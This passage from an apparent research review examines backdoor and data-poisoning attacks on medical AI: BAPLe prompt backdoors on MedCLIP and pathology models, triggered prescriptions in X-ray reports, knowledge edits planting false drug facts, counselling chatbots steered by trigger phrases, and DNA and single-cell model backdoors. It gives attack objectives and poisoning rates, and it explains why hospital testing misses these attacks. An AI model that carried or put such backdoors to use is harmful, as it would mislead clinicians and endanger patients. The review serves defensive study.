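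The untargeted attack, which used BadDist alone, did much less damage to accuracy on ordinary images. On a test set drawn from MIMIC, the original MedCLIP was right 55% of the time and the infected versions about 54%. On triggered images, accuracy fell to 21% with the patch and 13% with the Fourier trigger. Jin and colleagues describe the test as having ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. But the set's name, MIMIC-5x200, suggests five classes of 200 images. Guessing would then score 20%, and both triggers would have reduced the model to about chance or below.

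Changing parameters can also put backdoors into models that outline objects instead of naming them. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into the Segment Anything Model (SAM) that distorted, erased or invented outlines, with attack success rates of 91% to 92%. They tested SAM on images from chemistry laboratories, so the result does not show how well such an attack would work on scans or tissue slides.

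### BAPLe trains the prompt and the trigger together

BAPLe leaves both encoders exactly as the developer released them. Hanif and colleagues train only the prompt $p$ and a faint noise pattern $\delta$, which is the same for every image. In the notation that Khan and colleagues use for the attack, the search is for

$$\min_{p,\,\delta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f_\theta(x;p),\, y\big) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(B(x);p),\, \eta(y)\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

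This is the backdoor objective from the first section, except that the parameters $\theta$ are fixed and the attacker instead trains part of $B$, the function that adds the trigger. The condition on the right limits how much the noise can change any pixel. In the experiments the limit was 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice.

At each training step, the software encodes the phrases with the current prompt and encodes both ordinary and triggered images. It then calculates, through the encoders but without altering them, how small changes to the prompt $p$ and the noise $\delta$ would affect the errors. Changing the prompt moves the phrases' vectors, and changing the noise moves the triggered images' vectors. Training uses both changes to bring the triggered images and the target class's phrase together, while the first sum keeps ordinary images close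 to their correct phrases.

The trigger is partly visible. As well as the noise, Hanif and colleagues add a small patch designed to resemble the marks and logos often found on medical images.

The tests covered four models and six datasets. MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP classified chest X-rays from COVIDX, RSNA and MIMIC. PLIP and QuiltNet classified tissue images from Kather (nine kinds of colorectal tissue), PanNuke (many cancer types) and DigestPath (the digestive system). Each model had 32 training images per class, and each class was used in turn as the target.

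Hanif and colleagues compared BAPLe with three older attacks. BadNets adds a fixed patch, WaNet bends the image slightly, and FIBA, designed for medical images, alters the image's frequencies much as the Fourier trigger does. They tested two versions of each older attack, one that retrained the whole model and one that trained only a prompt.

The table shows the prompt-only results in per cent. Khan and colleagues reran BAPLe and copied the other figures from the original paper. "Best older attack" is the highest of the three older success rates.

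| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean prompt | Clean accuracy, BAPLe prompt | Success, best older attack | Success, BAPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVIDX | 82.2 | 81.3 | 51.1 | 99.6 |
| MedCLIP | RSNA | 60.3 | 61.0 | 37.3 | 99.5 |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC | 58.5 | 47.2 | 29.2 | 99.1 |
| BiomedCLIP | COVIDX | 84.3 | 84.1 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| BiomedCLIP | RSNA | 58.2 | 63.6 | 94.2 | 99.9 |
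| BiomedCLIP | MIMIC | 35.1 | 36.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| PLIP | Kather | 90.8 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 98.2 |
| PLIP | PanNuke | 81.1 | 83.4 | 74.8 | 96.4 |
| PLIP | DigestPath | 92.0 | 90.2 | 62.3 | 96.8 |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 89.9 | 89.3 | 18.5 | 95.5 |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 82.9 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 90.5 |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 90.6 | 90.3 | 54.7 | 82.0 |

BAPLe had the highest success rate in 11 of the 12 tests. The exception was BiomedCLIP on MIMIC, where BadNets reached 100%. Hanif and colleagues nonetheless write that BAPLe outperformed every older method on every dataset. When the older attacks could retrain the whole model, they did not do consistently better, and their success rates ranged from 33% to 95%. Hanif and colleagues attribute this to a large model overfitting a few hundred images.

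Much of BAPLe's advantage probably comes from its trainable trigger. The three older attacks use fixed triggers, which the model or prompt must learn from very few examples. BAPLe adjusts the trigger until the existing encoder responds to it. The comparison fairly tests which attack works best with little data, but it does not show that prompts are easier to infect than whole models.

The two success columns may also count different images. Khan and colleagues say they left out images of the target class, but Hanif and colleagues, who supplied the figures for the older attacks, do not mention doing so. If Hanif and colleagues counted every image, a model that ignored the trigger would score about 50% on COVIDX. The three older attacks scored 47% to 51% there on MedCLIP, so they may have had no effect. BAPLe scored far higher than such a model would under either method of counting.

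### How little data, and at what cost?

Hanif and colleagues stress that BAPLe needs few altered images. They report a poisoning rate of 5%, but their example from the Kather set, 8 altered images out of 288, is a rate of 2.8%. A 5% rate would be about 14 images. They do not explain the difference.

The discrepancy does not undermine the claim that a handful of images is enough. In a separate test with PLIP on Kather, the attack succeeded 95% of the time at a stated rate of 3%, and 59% of the time at 1%. With only two training images per class, or 18 in total, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. At a 5% rate, 18 images would include less than one altered example, so the attack may have had nothing to learn from. A lack of labelled images therefore limits this attacker, but a hospital's sample for a custom prompt could be large enough for the attack to work.

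In most tests the infected prompt classified ordinary images about as accurately as the clean prompt, and sometimes more accurately. The clear exception was MedCLIP on MIMIC, where accuracy on ordinary images fell from 58.5% to 47.2%. Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment and found exactly the same drop. In this test, all three older attacks stayed within 3 percentage points of the clean prompt. A user who had trained a clean prompt for comparison would notice the drop, but someone who received only the infected prompt might conclude that the task was difficult.

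Several of these models would be unfit for clinical use even without an attack. BiomedCLIP with a clean prompt classified only 35% of the MIMIC images correctly, and neither X-ray model got much above 60% on RSNA. A near-perfect attack on such a model is evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how the method would affect a system that a hospital would plausibly deploy. The tissue results are more worrying because PLIP and QuiltNet classified 81% to 92% of ordinary images correctly.

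### Moving an infected prompt to another model

In the transfer tests mentioned earlier, Khan and colleagues applied a prompt $p_s$ and noise $\delta_s$ from a source model to a receiving model. For comparison, they trained another prompt and noise pattern, $p_r$ and $\delta_r$, directly on the receiving model. They then calculated two differences:

$$\text{CAD} = A_r(p_r) - A_r(p_s), \qquad \text{BAD} = R_r(p_r, \delta_r) - R_r(p_s, \delta_s)$$

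$A_r$ is clean accuracy on the receiving model, and $R_r$ is the attack success rate on it. The Clean Accuracy Difference (CAD) is the clean accuracy lost by using a prompt trained on another model. The Backdoor Accuracy Difference (BAD) is the corresponding loss in attack success rate. An attacker wants both differences close to zero. If an attack trained on the receiving model succeeds 99% of the time and a transferred one succeeds 92% of the time, BAD is 0.07.

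Attacks on chest X-rays transferred well from MedCLIP to BiomedCLIP, with a BAD below 0.1, but poorly in the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues do not explain why, but BiomedCLIP may be more sensitive to patches. With a trained prompt, the fixed BadNets patch succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on BiomedCLIP but only 28% to 51% on MedCLIP. An attack trained on BiomedCLIP might therefore depend on a patch that has little effect on MedCLIP.

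Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet was about equally strong in both directions but varied with the dataset. It was weakest on Kather and strongest on DigestPath, where BAD was close to zero. But CAD on DigestPath was substantial. The transferred prompt kept the attack's strength there but lost much of its ordinary accuracy, so an adopter who tested it would have good reason to reject it.

The DigestPath result might not be a working backdoor. Khan and colleagues found a high attack success rate and low clean accuracy, which would also happen if the transferred prompt made the receiving model assign the target class to most images, with or without the trigger. Counting how often untriggered images from other classes receive the target label would test this.

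### Does BAPLe need the infected prompt?

BAPLe's noise might also work on a model with a clean prompt. It would then be a universal adversarial perturbation, a single fixed pattern that fools an untampered model on many different images. Replacing an infected prompt would give limited protection against it, and an attacker able to alter a hospital's images might not need to infect anything.

In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained such a pattern on 900 tissue images. They left the model unchanged and adjusted the pattern so that adding it to an image would change the model's vector for that image as much as possible. When they added the pattern to new images, the accuracy of a classifier built on the model UNI2-h fell from about 97% to 12%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine tissue classes.

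The same pattern also lowered the accuracy of models not used to train it, from 97% to 26% for Virchow2 and from 96% to 49% for Prov-GigaPath. Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect, so the damage came from the pattern's structure and not from a general loss of image quality.

This makes an adversarial explanation for BAPLe plausible, but the two attacks differ in important ways. The pathology pattern was untargeted and caused errors across many classes, while BAPLe has to make the model predict one particular class. The pathology models were image encoders with a separate classifier, whereas BAPLe attacks models that compare images with phrases. The pathology attack also had a higher noise limit, 20 brightness steps instead of 8, and Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the damage grew as they raised the limit.

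BAPLe's experiments show that both parts of the trigger can contribute. On PLIP with the Kather images, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with the patch but no learned noise, 94% with the noise but no patch, and 99.9% with both. The patch-only result suggests that the prompt accounts for much of the attack's success. The noise-only result is harder to interpret because the prompt and the noise were learned together, so either could be responsible.

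Khan and colleagues also compared the vectors of ordinary and triggered images. In many conventional backdoor attacks, triggered images form one tight cluster. With BAPLe, they shifted and regrouped but did not form a single cluster. Khan and colleagues suggest that the infected prompt moves the vector of the target class's phrase toward those of the triggered images, so the image vectors need to move less. The comparison is only weak evidence that the prompt plays this role, because it relies on t-SNE, which plots long vectors in two dimensions and can distort the distances between groups.

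The most direct test would apply BAPLe's finished trigger to a model whose prompt someone else had trained on clean images. Khan and colleagues did something close to this when testing a repair: they trained a new prompt on clean images, left the encoders unchanged and ran the model on images containing the old triggers. The model still classified these images as the target class between 5% and 67% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

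Ordinary mistakes cannot explain the highest figure, which came from QuiltNet on Kather. With the new prompt, QuiltNet assigned 67% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 95.5% under the infected prompt. It classified 96% of ordinary images correctly with the new prompt, so if its errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong classes, fewer than 1% of images would be assigned to any one of them. The effect was smaller for PLIP on the same dataset. It assigned 21% of triggered images to the target class, and ordinary errors would again account for less than 1%.

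The lowest success rate, 5%, was for MedCLIP on COVIDX. This is below the model's ordinary error rate of about 17%, so the trigger no longer helped the attacker. But Khan and colleagues had trained the new prompt, unlike a typical clean one, to keep its phrases' vectors away from those of the infected prompt, which probably made it harder for the old trigger to work. The repair method could therefore explain a low success rate, but a high one is difficult to explain unless the trigger has some effect of its own.

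BAPLe is probably a mixture of a backdoor and an adversarial attack, in proportions that vary between models. With QuiltNet on the Kather dataset, most of the effect seems to remain without the infected prompt, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the noise from that of the patch. The noise would also have to survive hospitals' image storage and processing, which these tests did not cover.

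Jin and colleagues' attack on MedCLIP is less open to this doubt because they chose their triggers in advance, without training them against the encoder, and the original MedCLIP barely distinguished triggered images from clean ones. Where the attack succeeded, the altered parameters are the most likely explanation.

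## Are medical models that write text or read genetic data vulnerable too?

Yes, they are vulnerable, at least in the laboratory. Researchers have put triggered backdoors into models that describe X-rays, hold counselling conversations, name cell types and continue DNA sequences. But in several of the main studies of medical language models, researchers planted false information that is active all the time, which is a different problem from a backdoor that needs a trigger. None of the experiments tested a model in patient care.

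### What counts as success when the output is text

A classifier either gives the target class or doesn't. A model that writes text produces one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, and many different texts can describe the same X-ray correctly. An attacker therefore doesn't need to replace the whole answer. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, define two smaller changes. If $y$ is the text the model would normally write, the attacker wants either

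$$y^{*} = \operatorname{rep}(y, s, t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad y^{*} = y \oplus t$$

The first replaces a chosen word $s$ with another word $t$ if $s$ occurs in the text. The second adds a fixed sentence $t$ to an otherwise normal answer.

Suppose a report describes a collapsed lung correctly but puts it on the left instead of the right. Most of the report would match the image, so a doctor who had confirmed the first few statements might trust the rest. Such an error could be more dangerous than a nonsensical report, which nobody would act on.

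Attack success rate should be read alongside the false activation rate, the share of ordinary inputs for which the infected model also produces the attacker's output. When Yuan and colleagues left clean examples out of the training objective, the model added the attacker's sentence to every triggered image, for an attack success rate of 100%. But the behaviour was not hidden, because the model also added the sentence to every ordinary image.

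The attack also worked better when the model gave longer answers. On LLaVA, a general-purpose model that takes an image and a written instruction, the added sentence appeared in 99.6% of detailed image descriptions on average, but in only 28% of short answers to questions. Yuan and colleagues think a long addition fits poorly after a short answer. If so, a model that writes full radiology reports would be more vulnerable than one that answers "yes" or "no".

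### An unwanted prescription in an X-ray report

For their medical test, Yuan and colleagues took 2,000 images from a public collection of chest X-rays and had GPT-4 write a description of each. They then trained the model to add a recommendation for a made-up medicine whenever the image contained the trigger, a mark like the "L" that radiographers use to show the patient's left side.

In a test on 50 images, the infected model recommended the medicine 98% of the time with the trigger and once without it, a false activation rate of 2%. The clean model never recommended it. The medicine's name was invented and could hardly appear by chance, so chance matches do not inflate these figures as they do for some attacks on classifiers.

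Fifty images are enough to show that the attack works on this kind of X-ray. If they were a random sample, 49 successes would give a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to almost 100%. Yuan and colleagues repeated a test on everyday photographs, using 50 to 1,000 images, and the success rate stayed between 98% and 100%.

Fifty images give much less information about false activations. One false activation in 50 images is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 11%. A hospital that processed 1,000 ordinary X-rays a week could get anywhere from almost no spurious recommendations to more than 100. At the upper end, staff would soon notice that something was wrong.

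Yuan and colleagues attribute the false activation to the difficulty of picking out the trigger against an X-ray background. The model might also mistake the genuine side markers on many ordinary X-rays for the trigger. A larger test could compare ordinary images with and without such markers.

The experiment also did not measure whether the X-ray descriptions were correct, and GPT-4, not radiologists, wrote the reference texts. The models in the study were general-purpose. A doctor would probably question a medicine that doesn't exist. A real drug that suited the patient's apparent condition would be harder to spot, but Yuan and colleagues did not test one.

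### How editing a stored fact works

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used the parameter editing mentioned earlier to plant more than a thousand false medical statements.

Language models consist of many layers, and some of the matrices inside them behave roughly like a lookup table. A vector $k$ that represents a subject, such as insulin, goes in. A vector $v$ comes out and pushes the model toward associated words, such as "high blood sugar". To plant a false association, the attacker chooses a different output $v^{*}$ and adds a small correction to the matrix $W$:

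$$W' = W + ab^{\top}, \qquad W'k = v^{*}$$

The correction $ab^{\top}$ is the product of two vectors, so for another subject with vector $k'$, it changes the output by $a(b^{\top}k')$. This change is close to zero when $b$ and $k'$ are nearly at right angles, so an edit can redirect "insulin" toward "low blood sugar" while leaving most other associations almost unchanged.

Han and colleagues tested edits of this kind on 1,025 false biomedical statements. Each edit changed a part of the model that held about 1.1% of its parameters. The edits made the correct completion less probable and the false one much more probable, even when the researchers rephrased the question. The errors also spread to related text. For example, after an edit that presented nitroprusside, a drug for high blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar, the model repeated the claim in several other contexts.

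Han and colleagues cite the model's unchanged perplexity as evidence that it otherwise behaved normally. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in ordinary text, with lower values meaning better predictions. It is a weak test of medical knowledge because a model can predict most words well and still get a drug's maximum dose wrong.

Exam scores would be little better at revealing a single edit. If one edited fact causes one wrong answer on a 1,000-question test, the score falls by 0.1 percentage points. Tests cover few of the facts a model might get wrong, so the attacker needs no special technique to keep scores nearly unchanged.

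The attack was less complete on a newer model, Llama-3 8B. Han and colleagues altered the model using 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing examination. It then answered those questions differently 36% of the time. That is a large change, but a different answer isn't always a wrong one.

Unlike a triggered backdoor, an edit of this kind makes the model give false information to anyone who asks about the subject. A hospital could therefore find the edit, but only if it thought to ask the right question.

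### Training a model on harmful advice

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, planted harmful advice through data poisoning. They used 1,000 discharge notes for fine-tuning and 200 for testing, all from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. For each note, a language model wrote a normal and a harmful answer to each of three questions: whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order.

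The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, added ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or recommended unnecessary scans. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on either the normal or the harmful answers. For two of the models, the table shows the share of test patients who received each recommendation.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o, normal answers | GPT-4o, harmful answers | Llama-3.3 70B, normal answers | Llama-3.3 70B, harmful answers |
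|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

These experiments used no hidden trigger either. Yang and colleagues describe triggered backdoors in their introduction, but their poisoned models gave harmful advice about ordinary patient notes. Anyone who tested the vaccine question on a few patients would notice the change. Excessive CT scan recommendations would be harder to notice, because GPT-4o already recommended a scan for three-quarters of patients after normal fine-tuning.

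Even untampered models disagreed widely. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the Covid-19 vaccine for every test patient, while Llama-2 70B recommended it for only 8%. The patient notes date from 2001 to 2012, before Covid-19 existed, so they contain no real vaccination decisions to check the answers against. A hospital that saw a model advise against vaccination could not tell from that alone whether someone had poisoned the model.

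The harmful answers included reasons, such as a claim that the vaccine might worsen the patient's existing illness. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy was below 1% when they asked it to distinguish normal from malicious answers. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the figure is probably the share of malicious answers that GPT-4 recognized.

Yang and colleagues also compared poisoned and clean versions of GPT-4o on three medical question sets and concluded that they performed equally well, which somewhat overstates how well the poisoned versions did. The version trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, against 73.6% for its clean counterpart. The version trained on dangerous prescriptions scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, against 67.7%. Both gaps are at least three times the statistical error. But a hospital would notice them only if it had a clean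 version to compare, and other scores barely moved or rose slightly.

How much poisoned data an attacker needs to corrupt a language model depends on the goal. Yang and colleagues found that large changes in advice required a high proportion of harmful answers. The effect on CT and X-ray recommendations levelled off only when harmful answers made up about 75% of the fine-tuning data. Goh and colleagues cite work by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training tokens. That model became more likely to write harmful medical text, while its scores on standard medical benchmarks stayed similar. Making errors somewhat more common takes far less poisoned data than reversing a model's advice for nearly every patient, and neither attack depends on a trigger.

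### Triggered backdoors in clinical notes and conversations

The clearest triggered attack on clinical notes is BadCLM, which Lyu (2025) describes in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*. It targets a model that predicts from hospital notes whether a patient will die in hospital. The attacker inserts a short, meaningless string of letters into some training notes and changes their labels. Training also pushes the model's attention mechanism, which weighs the words in its input, to concentrate on that string. The model then assigns notes containing the string to the class the attacker chose.

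BadCLM attacks models that read text but output a class, so the usual attack success rate applies. Its trigger is unlikely to appear in a real note by chance.

An attacker can do more with a conversational model, because it can steer a person over many replies. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) studies this in psychological counselling. In its scenario, two people pose as a client and a counsellor and contribute conversations to a training collection. A developer who fine-tunes a model on the collection unknowingly plants the backdoor.

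The trigger is a phrase that a client might use naturally, so the attacker doesn't need to take part in later conversations. Let $h$ be an ordinary conversation so far, $\tilde{h}$ the same conversation with the trigger, and $r^{*}$ a reply that serves the attacker. The attacker wants

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(r^{*}\mid\tilde{h})}{\pi_\theta(r^{*}\mid h)} \gg 1, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{clean}}(\cdot\mid h)\big) \approx 0$$

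where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each possible reply from the infected version and $\pi_{\text{clean}}$ gives the same for a clean model. The first condition makes the attacker's reply much more likely after the trigger. The second keeps the two models' replies to ordinary conversations nearly the same. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical.

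Xia and colleagues built three versions. The first changes only the reply right after the trigger, and the second spreads its influence over three planned replies. The third was trained on 15 manipulated replies per conversation so that it would keep steering even if the client hesitated or changed the subject. They fine-tuned two general-purpose models, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on two sets of counselling conversations. All three versions worked as intended, and the models otherwise kept most of their usual quality.

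The attack succeeds if the conversation moves toward the treatment the attacker prefers, even if every reply sounds reasonable. This makes it harder to score, and harder for a client to recognize, than an attack that adds a sentence. Harmful guidance of this kind might not be evidence of an attacker. Xia and colleagues mention a lawsuit, filed in October 2026, that does not involve a backdoor. It alleges that ChatGPT led a patient with epilepsy to stop taking her medication and hide this from her doctors.

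Of the language model attacks described here, this one comes closest to what a patient might encounter, because people could use such a chatbot without a clinician present. But the experiments were offline and do not show whether real clients would follow the advice.

### Models that read single cells

Single-cell models read the measured activity of thousands of genes in an individual cell. Researchers fine-tune them for tasks such as naming the cell's type. In *Unveiling potential threats*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked the single-cell models scGPT, scBERT and GeneFormer.

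For scGPT and scBERT, the trigger was a pattern across the whole cell. Feng and colleagues set weak gene activity to zero and slightly changed the remaining values while keeping the total measurement constant. They altered pancreas cells equal in number to 5% of the training set and relabelled them as the target class, a type of hormone-producing cell. In a two-dimensional plot, the altered cells were scattered among ordinary ones. GeneFormer uses the ranking of genes by activity instead of the measured values, so Feng and colleagues designed a separate trigger for it.

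All three attacks almost always worked. GeneFormer's clean accuracy was 86.2% after normal fine-tuning and 85.7% in the infected version, with an attack success rate of 100% averaged over different target classes. scGPT's clean accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.2%, with an attack success rate of 97.6%. scBERT's clean accuracy rose from 96.6% to 96.8%, with an attack success rate of 100%.

Feng and colleagues infected the models during fine-tuning, starting from clean official checkpoints. Their results therefore apply to someone who downloads an infected fine-tuned model or uses poisoned data. The results do not show that an infected pre-trained model would stay infected after a laboratory fine-tuned it on clean data.

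Labeling pancreas cells is mainly a research task. A wrong label might mislead a study of disease or a search for a drug, but other experiments would normally follow before anyone changed a patient's treatment. To trigger the backdoor, someone would also have to alter the gene measurements. Feng and colleagues suggest that a sequencing company could do this, or a researcher who wanted to fake a result. Such a researcher could do so without a backdoor by changing the labels in the final results.

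### Models that read DNA

DNA language models learn to predict the next letters in a genetic sequence. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) put backdoors into two of these models during pre-training. They used a small, 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2 and an 800-million-parameter model from the GENERator family. In later tests, they used the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

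The researchers inserted a short DNA sequence, the trigger, into some of the training data and replaced the letters after it with a fixed text, in most cases a long run of the letter A. In the small Evo 2 model, all three triggers they tried eventually produced that text in all 50 test sequences that contained them. The triggers had no detectable effect when poisoned examples made up less than about 0.35% of the training data, but all three worked reliably by 1%. Performance on ordinary DNA did not measurably change.

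Koilakos and colleagues added more poisoned data toward the end of training, when little training remained to undo its effect. They acknowledge that this favours the attack, so a real attacker who could not control the order of the data might need more than 1%.

In GENERator, two of the triggers worked and one failed completely. This model reads DNA in blocks of six letters, and the failed trigger ended in one of the commonest blocks. Koilakos and colleagues compared the number of poisoned examples with the number of times the trigger's last block occurred in the training data:

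$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{adv}}}{N_{\text{nat}}}$$

The failed trigger had about 27,000 poisoned examples against 31 million natural occurrences, so $\rho$ was about 0.0009, compared with about 0.004 for the two triggers that worked. The natural occurrences kept reinforcing what normally follows that block, which outweighed the effect of the poisoned examples.

Here, 27,000 poisoned examples had no effect because the trigger looked too much like common data. This complicates the claim by Abtahi and colleagues that 100 to 500 are typically enough, whatever the size of the dataset. An attack's success depends on both the number of poisoned examples and how often clean data contradict them.

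Koilakos and colleagues also poisoned a LoRA adapter for the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, using fine-tuning data from ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants and their medical interpretation. The trigger counted as successful only if the next 520 letters were all A's. It succeeded 12% of the time with 860 poisoned sequences out of 50,000, and 76% of the time with 1,720. The adapter never produced this output on ordinary test sequences without the trigger, but when more of the data was poisoned, it sometimes did on natural sequences that resembled the trigger.

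The two pre-trained models showed a similar leak. When Koilakos and colleagues changed one letter of a working trigger, the altered version still activated the backdoor between 26% and 86% of the time, depending on the model and the trigger. A patient's DNA might therefore activate such a backdoor without anyone inserting the trigger, which would also make it easier to discover by accident.

Even so, a laboratory would quickly notice that a long run of A's was wrong. A clinical system would more likely use the model to judge whether a patient's variant is harmful, and none of the triggered attacks tested that use.

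Koilakos and colleagues did test it in a separate experiment without a trigger. They trained a simple classifier on Evo 2's output to separate harmful from harmless variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, after reversing some of the training labels in one region of the gene. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful variant above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

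AUROC in that region fell from 0.849 to 0.415, which is worse than guessing, when every label there was reversed. Those labels made up 1,736 of the 3,644 in the whole dataset. With 10% of the region's labels reversed, AUROC was still 0.826. This is the DNA result most relevant to patients, because BRCA1 findings influence decisions about preventive surgery. However, the attack is ordinary data poisoning that affects every variant in the region, and the drop to 0.415 assumes that nobody notices that nearly half the dataset's labels are wrong.

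### The experiments compared

| Model and study | Trigger | Stage of infection | Sample size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray description model (Yuan and colleagues) | Side marker on the image | Further training of a released model | 2,000 images to build, 50 to test | 98% attack success, 2% false activation |
| Counselling chatbots (Xia and colleagues) | Natural phrase | Fine-tuning | Two models, two sets of conversations | All three versions steered conversations as intended |
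| Clinical note classifiers (Lyu) | Meaningless string of letters | Training on labelled notes | Hospital notes from MIMIC-III | Triggered notes received the target class |
| Edited Llama-3 8B (Han and colleagues) | None | Direct change to parameters | 1,048 false statements | 36% of answers changed |
| Llama-3.3 70B trained on harmful advice (Yang and colleagues) | None | Fine-tuning | 1,000 notes to train, 200 to test | Vaccine recommended for 13% of patients instead of 100% |
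| scGPT and scBERT (Feng and colleagues) | Pattern of gene activity | Fine-tuning | Altered cells equal to 5% of the training set | 97.6% and 100% attack success |
| GeneFormer (Feng and colleagues) | Pattern in the ranking of genes | Fine-tuning | One main dataset and three further ones | 100% attack success on the main dataset |
| Evo 2, 100 million parameters (Koilakos and colleagues) | Short DNA sequence | Pre-training | Up to about 1% of training data poisoned; 50 test sequences per trigger | 100% attack success for all three triggers |
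| GENERator, 800 million parameters (Koilakos and colleagues) | Short DNA sequence | Pre-training | Up to 2% of training data poisoned; 50 test sequences per trigger | Two triggers worked more than 95% of the time, one failed |
| Adapter for Evo 2 7B (Koilakos and colleagues) | Short DNA sequence | LoRA fine-tuning | 1,720 of 50,000 sequences poisoned | 76% attack success, no false activations on ordinary DNA |
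| BRCA1 classifier (Koilakos and colleagues) | None | Training labels | 1,736 of 3,644 labels reversed | AUROC in the targeted region fell from 0.849 to 0.415 |

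## Would a hospital's own testing and fine-tuning catch or remove the backdoor?

A hospital's ordinary tests would probably miss a well-made backdoor, because they don't include the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning erases some backdoors and leaves others working. Researchers have also built backdoors that do nothing until the victim adapts the model.

### Why ordinary test images do not reveal the trigger's effect

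A hospital normally tests a model on its own past cases. Suppose a share $q$ of those images contains the trigger. The accuracy the hospital measures is then

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{trig}}$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on ordinary images and $A_{\text{trig}}$ is accuracy on triggered ones. If no test image contains the trigger, $q$ is zero and the second term disappears. The result is the same whether the model gets every triggered image right or every one wrong. Adding more ordinary images gives a more precise value for $A_{\text{clean}}$ but no information about $A_{\text{trig}}$.

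A larger test set helps only if the trigger sometimes occurs naturally. Suppose the trigger is a mark that appears on one X-ray in 10,000. A test with 1,000 X-rays has about a 10% chance of including it, and a test with 10,000 has about a 63% chance. Even then, the hospital would see only one or two extra wrong answers. A model with 84% accuracy makes about 1,600 mistakes on 10,000 images, so the hospital would have no reason to single out the extra ones.

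Harder test questions have the same limitation. Goh and colleagues recommend testing language models on complex clinical cases, where they expect a poisoned model to reveal its faulty reasoning. This could expose false information that is always active, such as the edited facts described earlier. But a model whose backdoor needs a trigger reasons normally until the trigger appears, however hard the case is.

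### How many images would reveal a small loss of accuracy?

A backdoor can leave an indirect sign by slightly lowering clean accuracy. To look for it, a hospital could compare the suspect model with a clean one. If it tests each model on a separate set of images, the number of images needed per model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

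where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' true accuracies. A significance level of 5% means that the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the models are equally accurate. A power of 80% means that it detects a real difference of the given size 80% of the time. With these choices, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

The table applies the formula to two pairs of accuracies from the BAPLe experiments.

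| | BiomedCLIP on COVIDX | MedCLIP on MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a clean prompt, $p_1$ | 0.843 | 0.585 |
| Accuracy with an infected prompt, $p_2$ | 0.841 | 0.472 |
| Difference | 0.002 | 0.113 |
| Images needed per model | about 522,000 | about 300 |

A hospital that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week would need ten years to collect enough images to test one BiomedCLIP prompt, but only a few days for MedCLIP. Halving the difference between clean and infected accuracy quadruples the number of images needed. The infected accuracies are averages over different target classes, so a single infected prompt could be easier or harder to tell from a clean one than these estimates suggest.

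Testing both models on the same images is usually more efficient. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not help to separate them. If $b$ is the share of images that only the clean model gets right and $c$ is the share that only the infected one gets right, the number of images needed is approximately

$$n_{\text{paired}} = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

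The difference $b-c$ equals $p_1-p_2$, which is still 0.002 for BiomedCLIP. If exactly one of the models is right on 2% of the images, the hospital needs about 39,000 images. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, $b+c$ rises to about 27% and the required number returns to 522,000. The two BiomedCLIP prompts use the same encoders, so their mistakes probably overlap a lot, but the published accuracies do not show how much.

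Both methods require a clean model that the hospital trusts. The threat model in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a language model typically cannot compare it with the original weights. A hospital in that position would know that its model scores 84.1%, but not that a clean one would score 84.3%. Even if the hospital could get the original release, the suspect copy might differ from it for a legitimate reason, such as extra training on medical images.

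A drop in accuracy wouldn't prove that someone had planted a backdoor, because two clean prompts trained on different small samples would also differ in accuracy. A backdoor also doesn't always lower accuracy, as Hanif and colleagues found with BiomedCLIP on RSNA.

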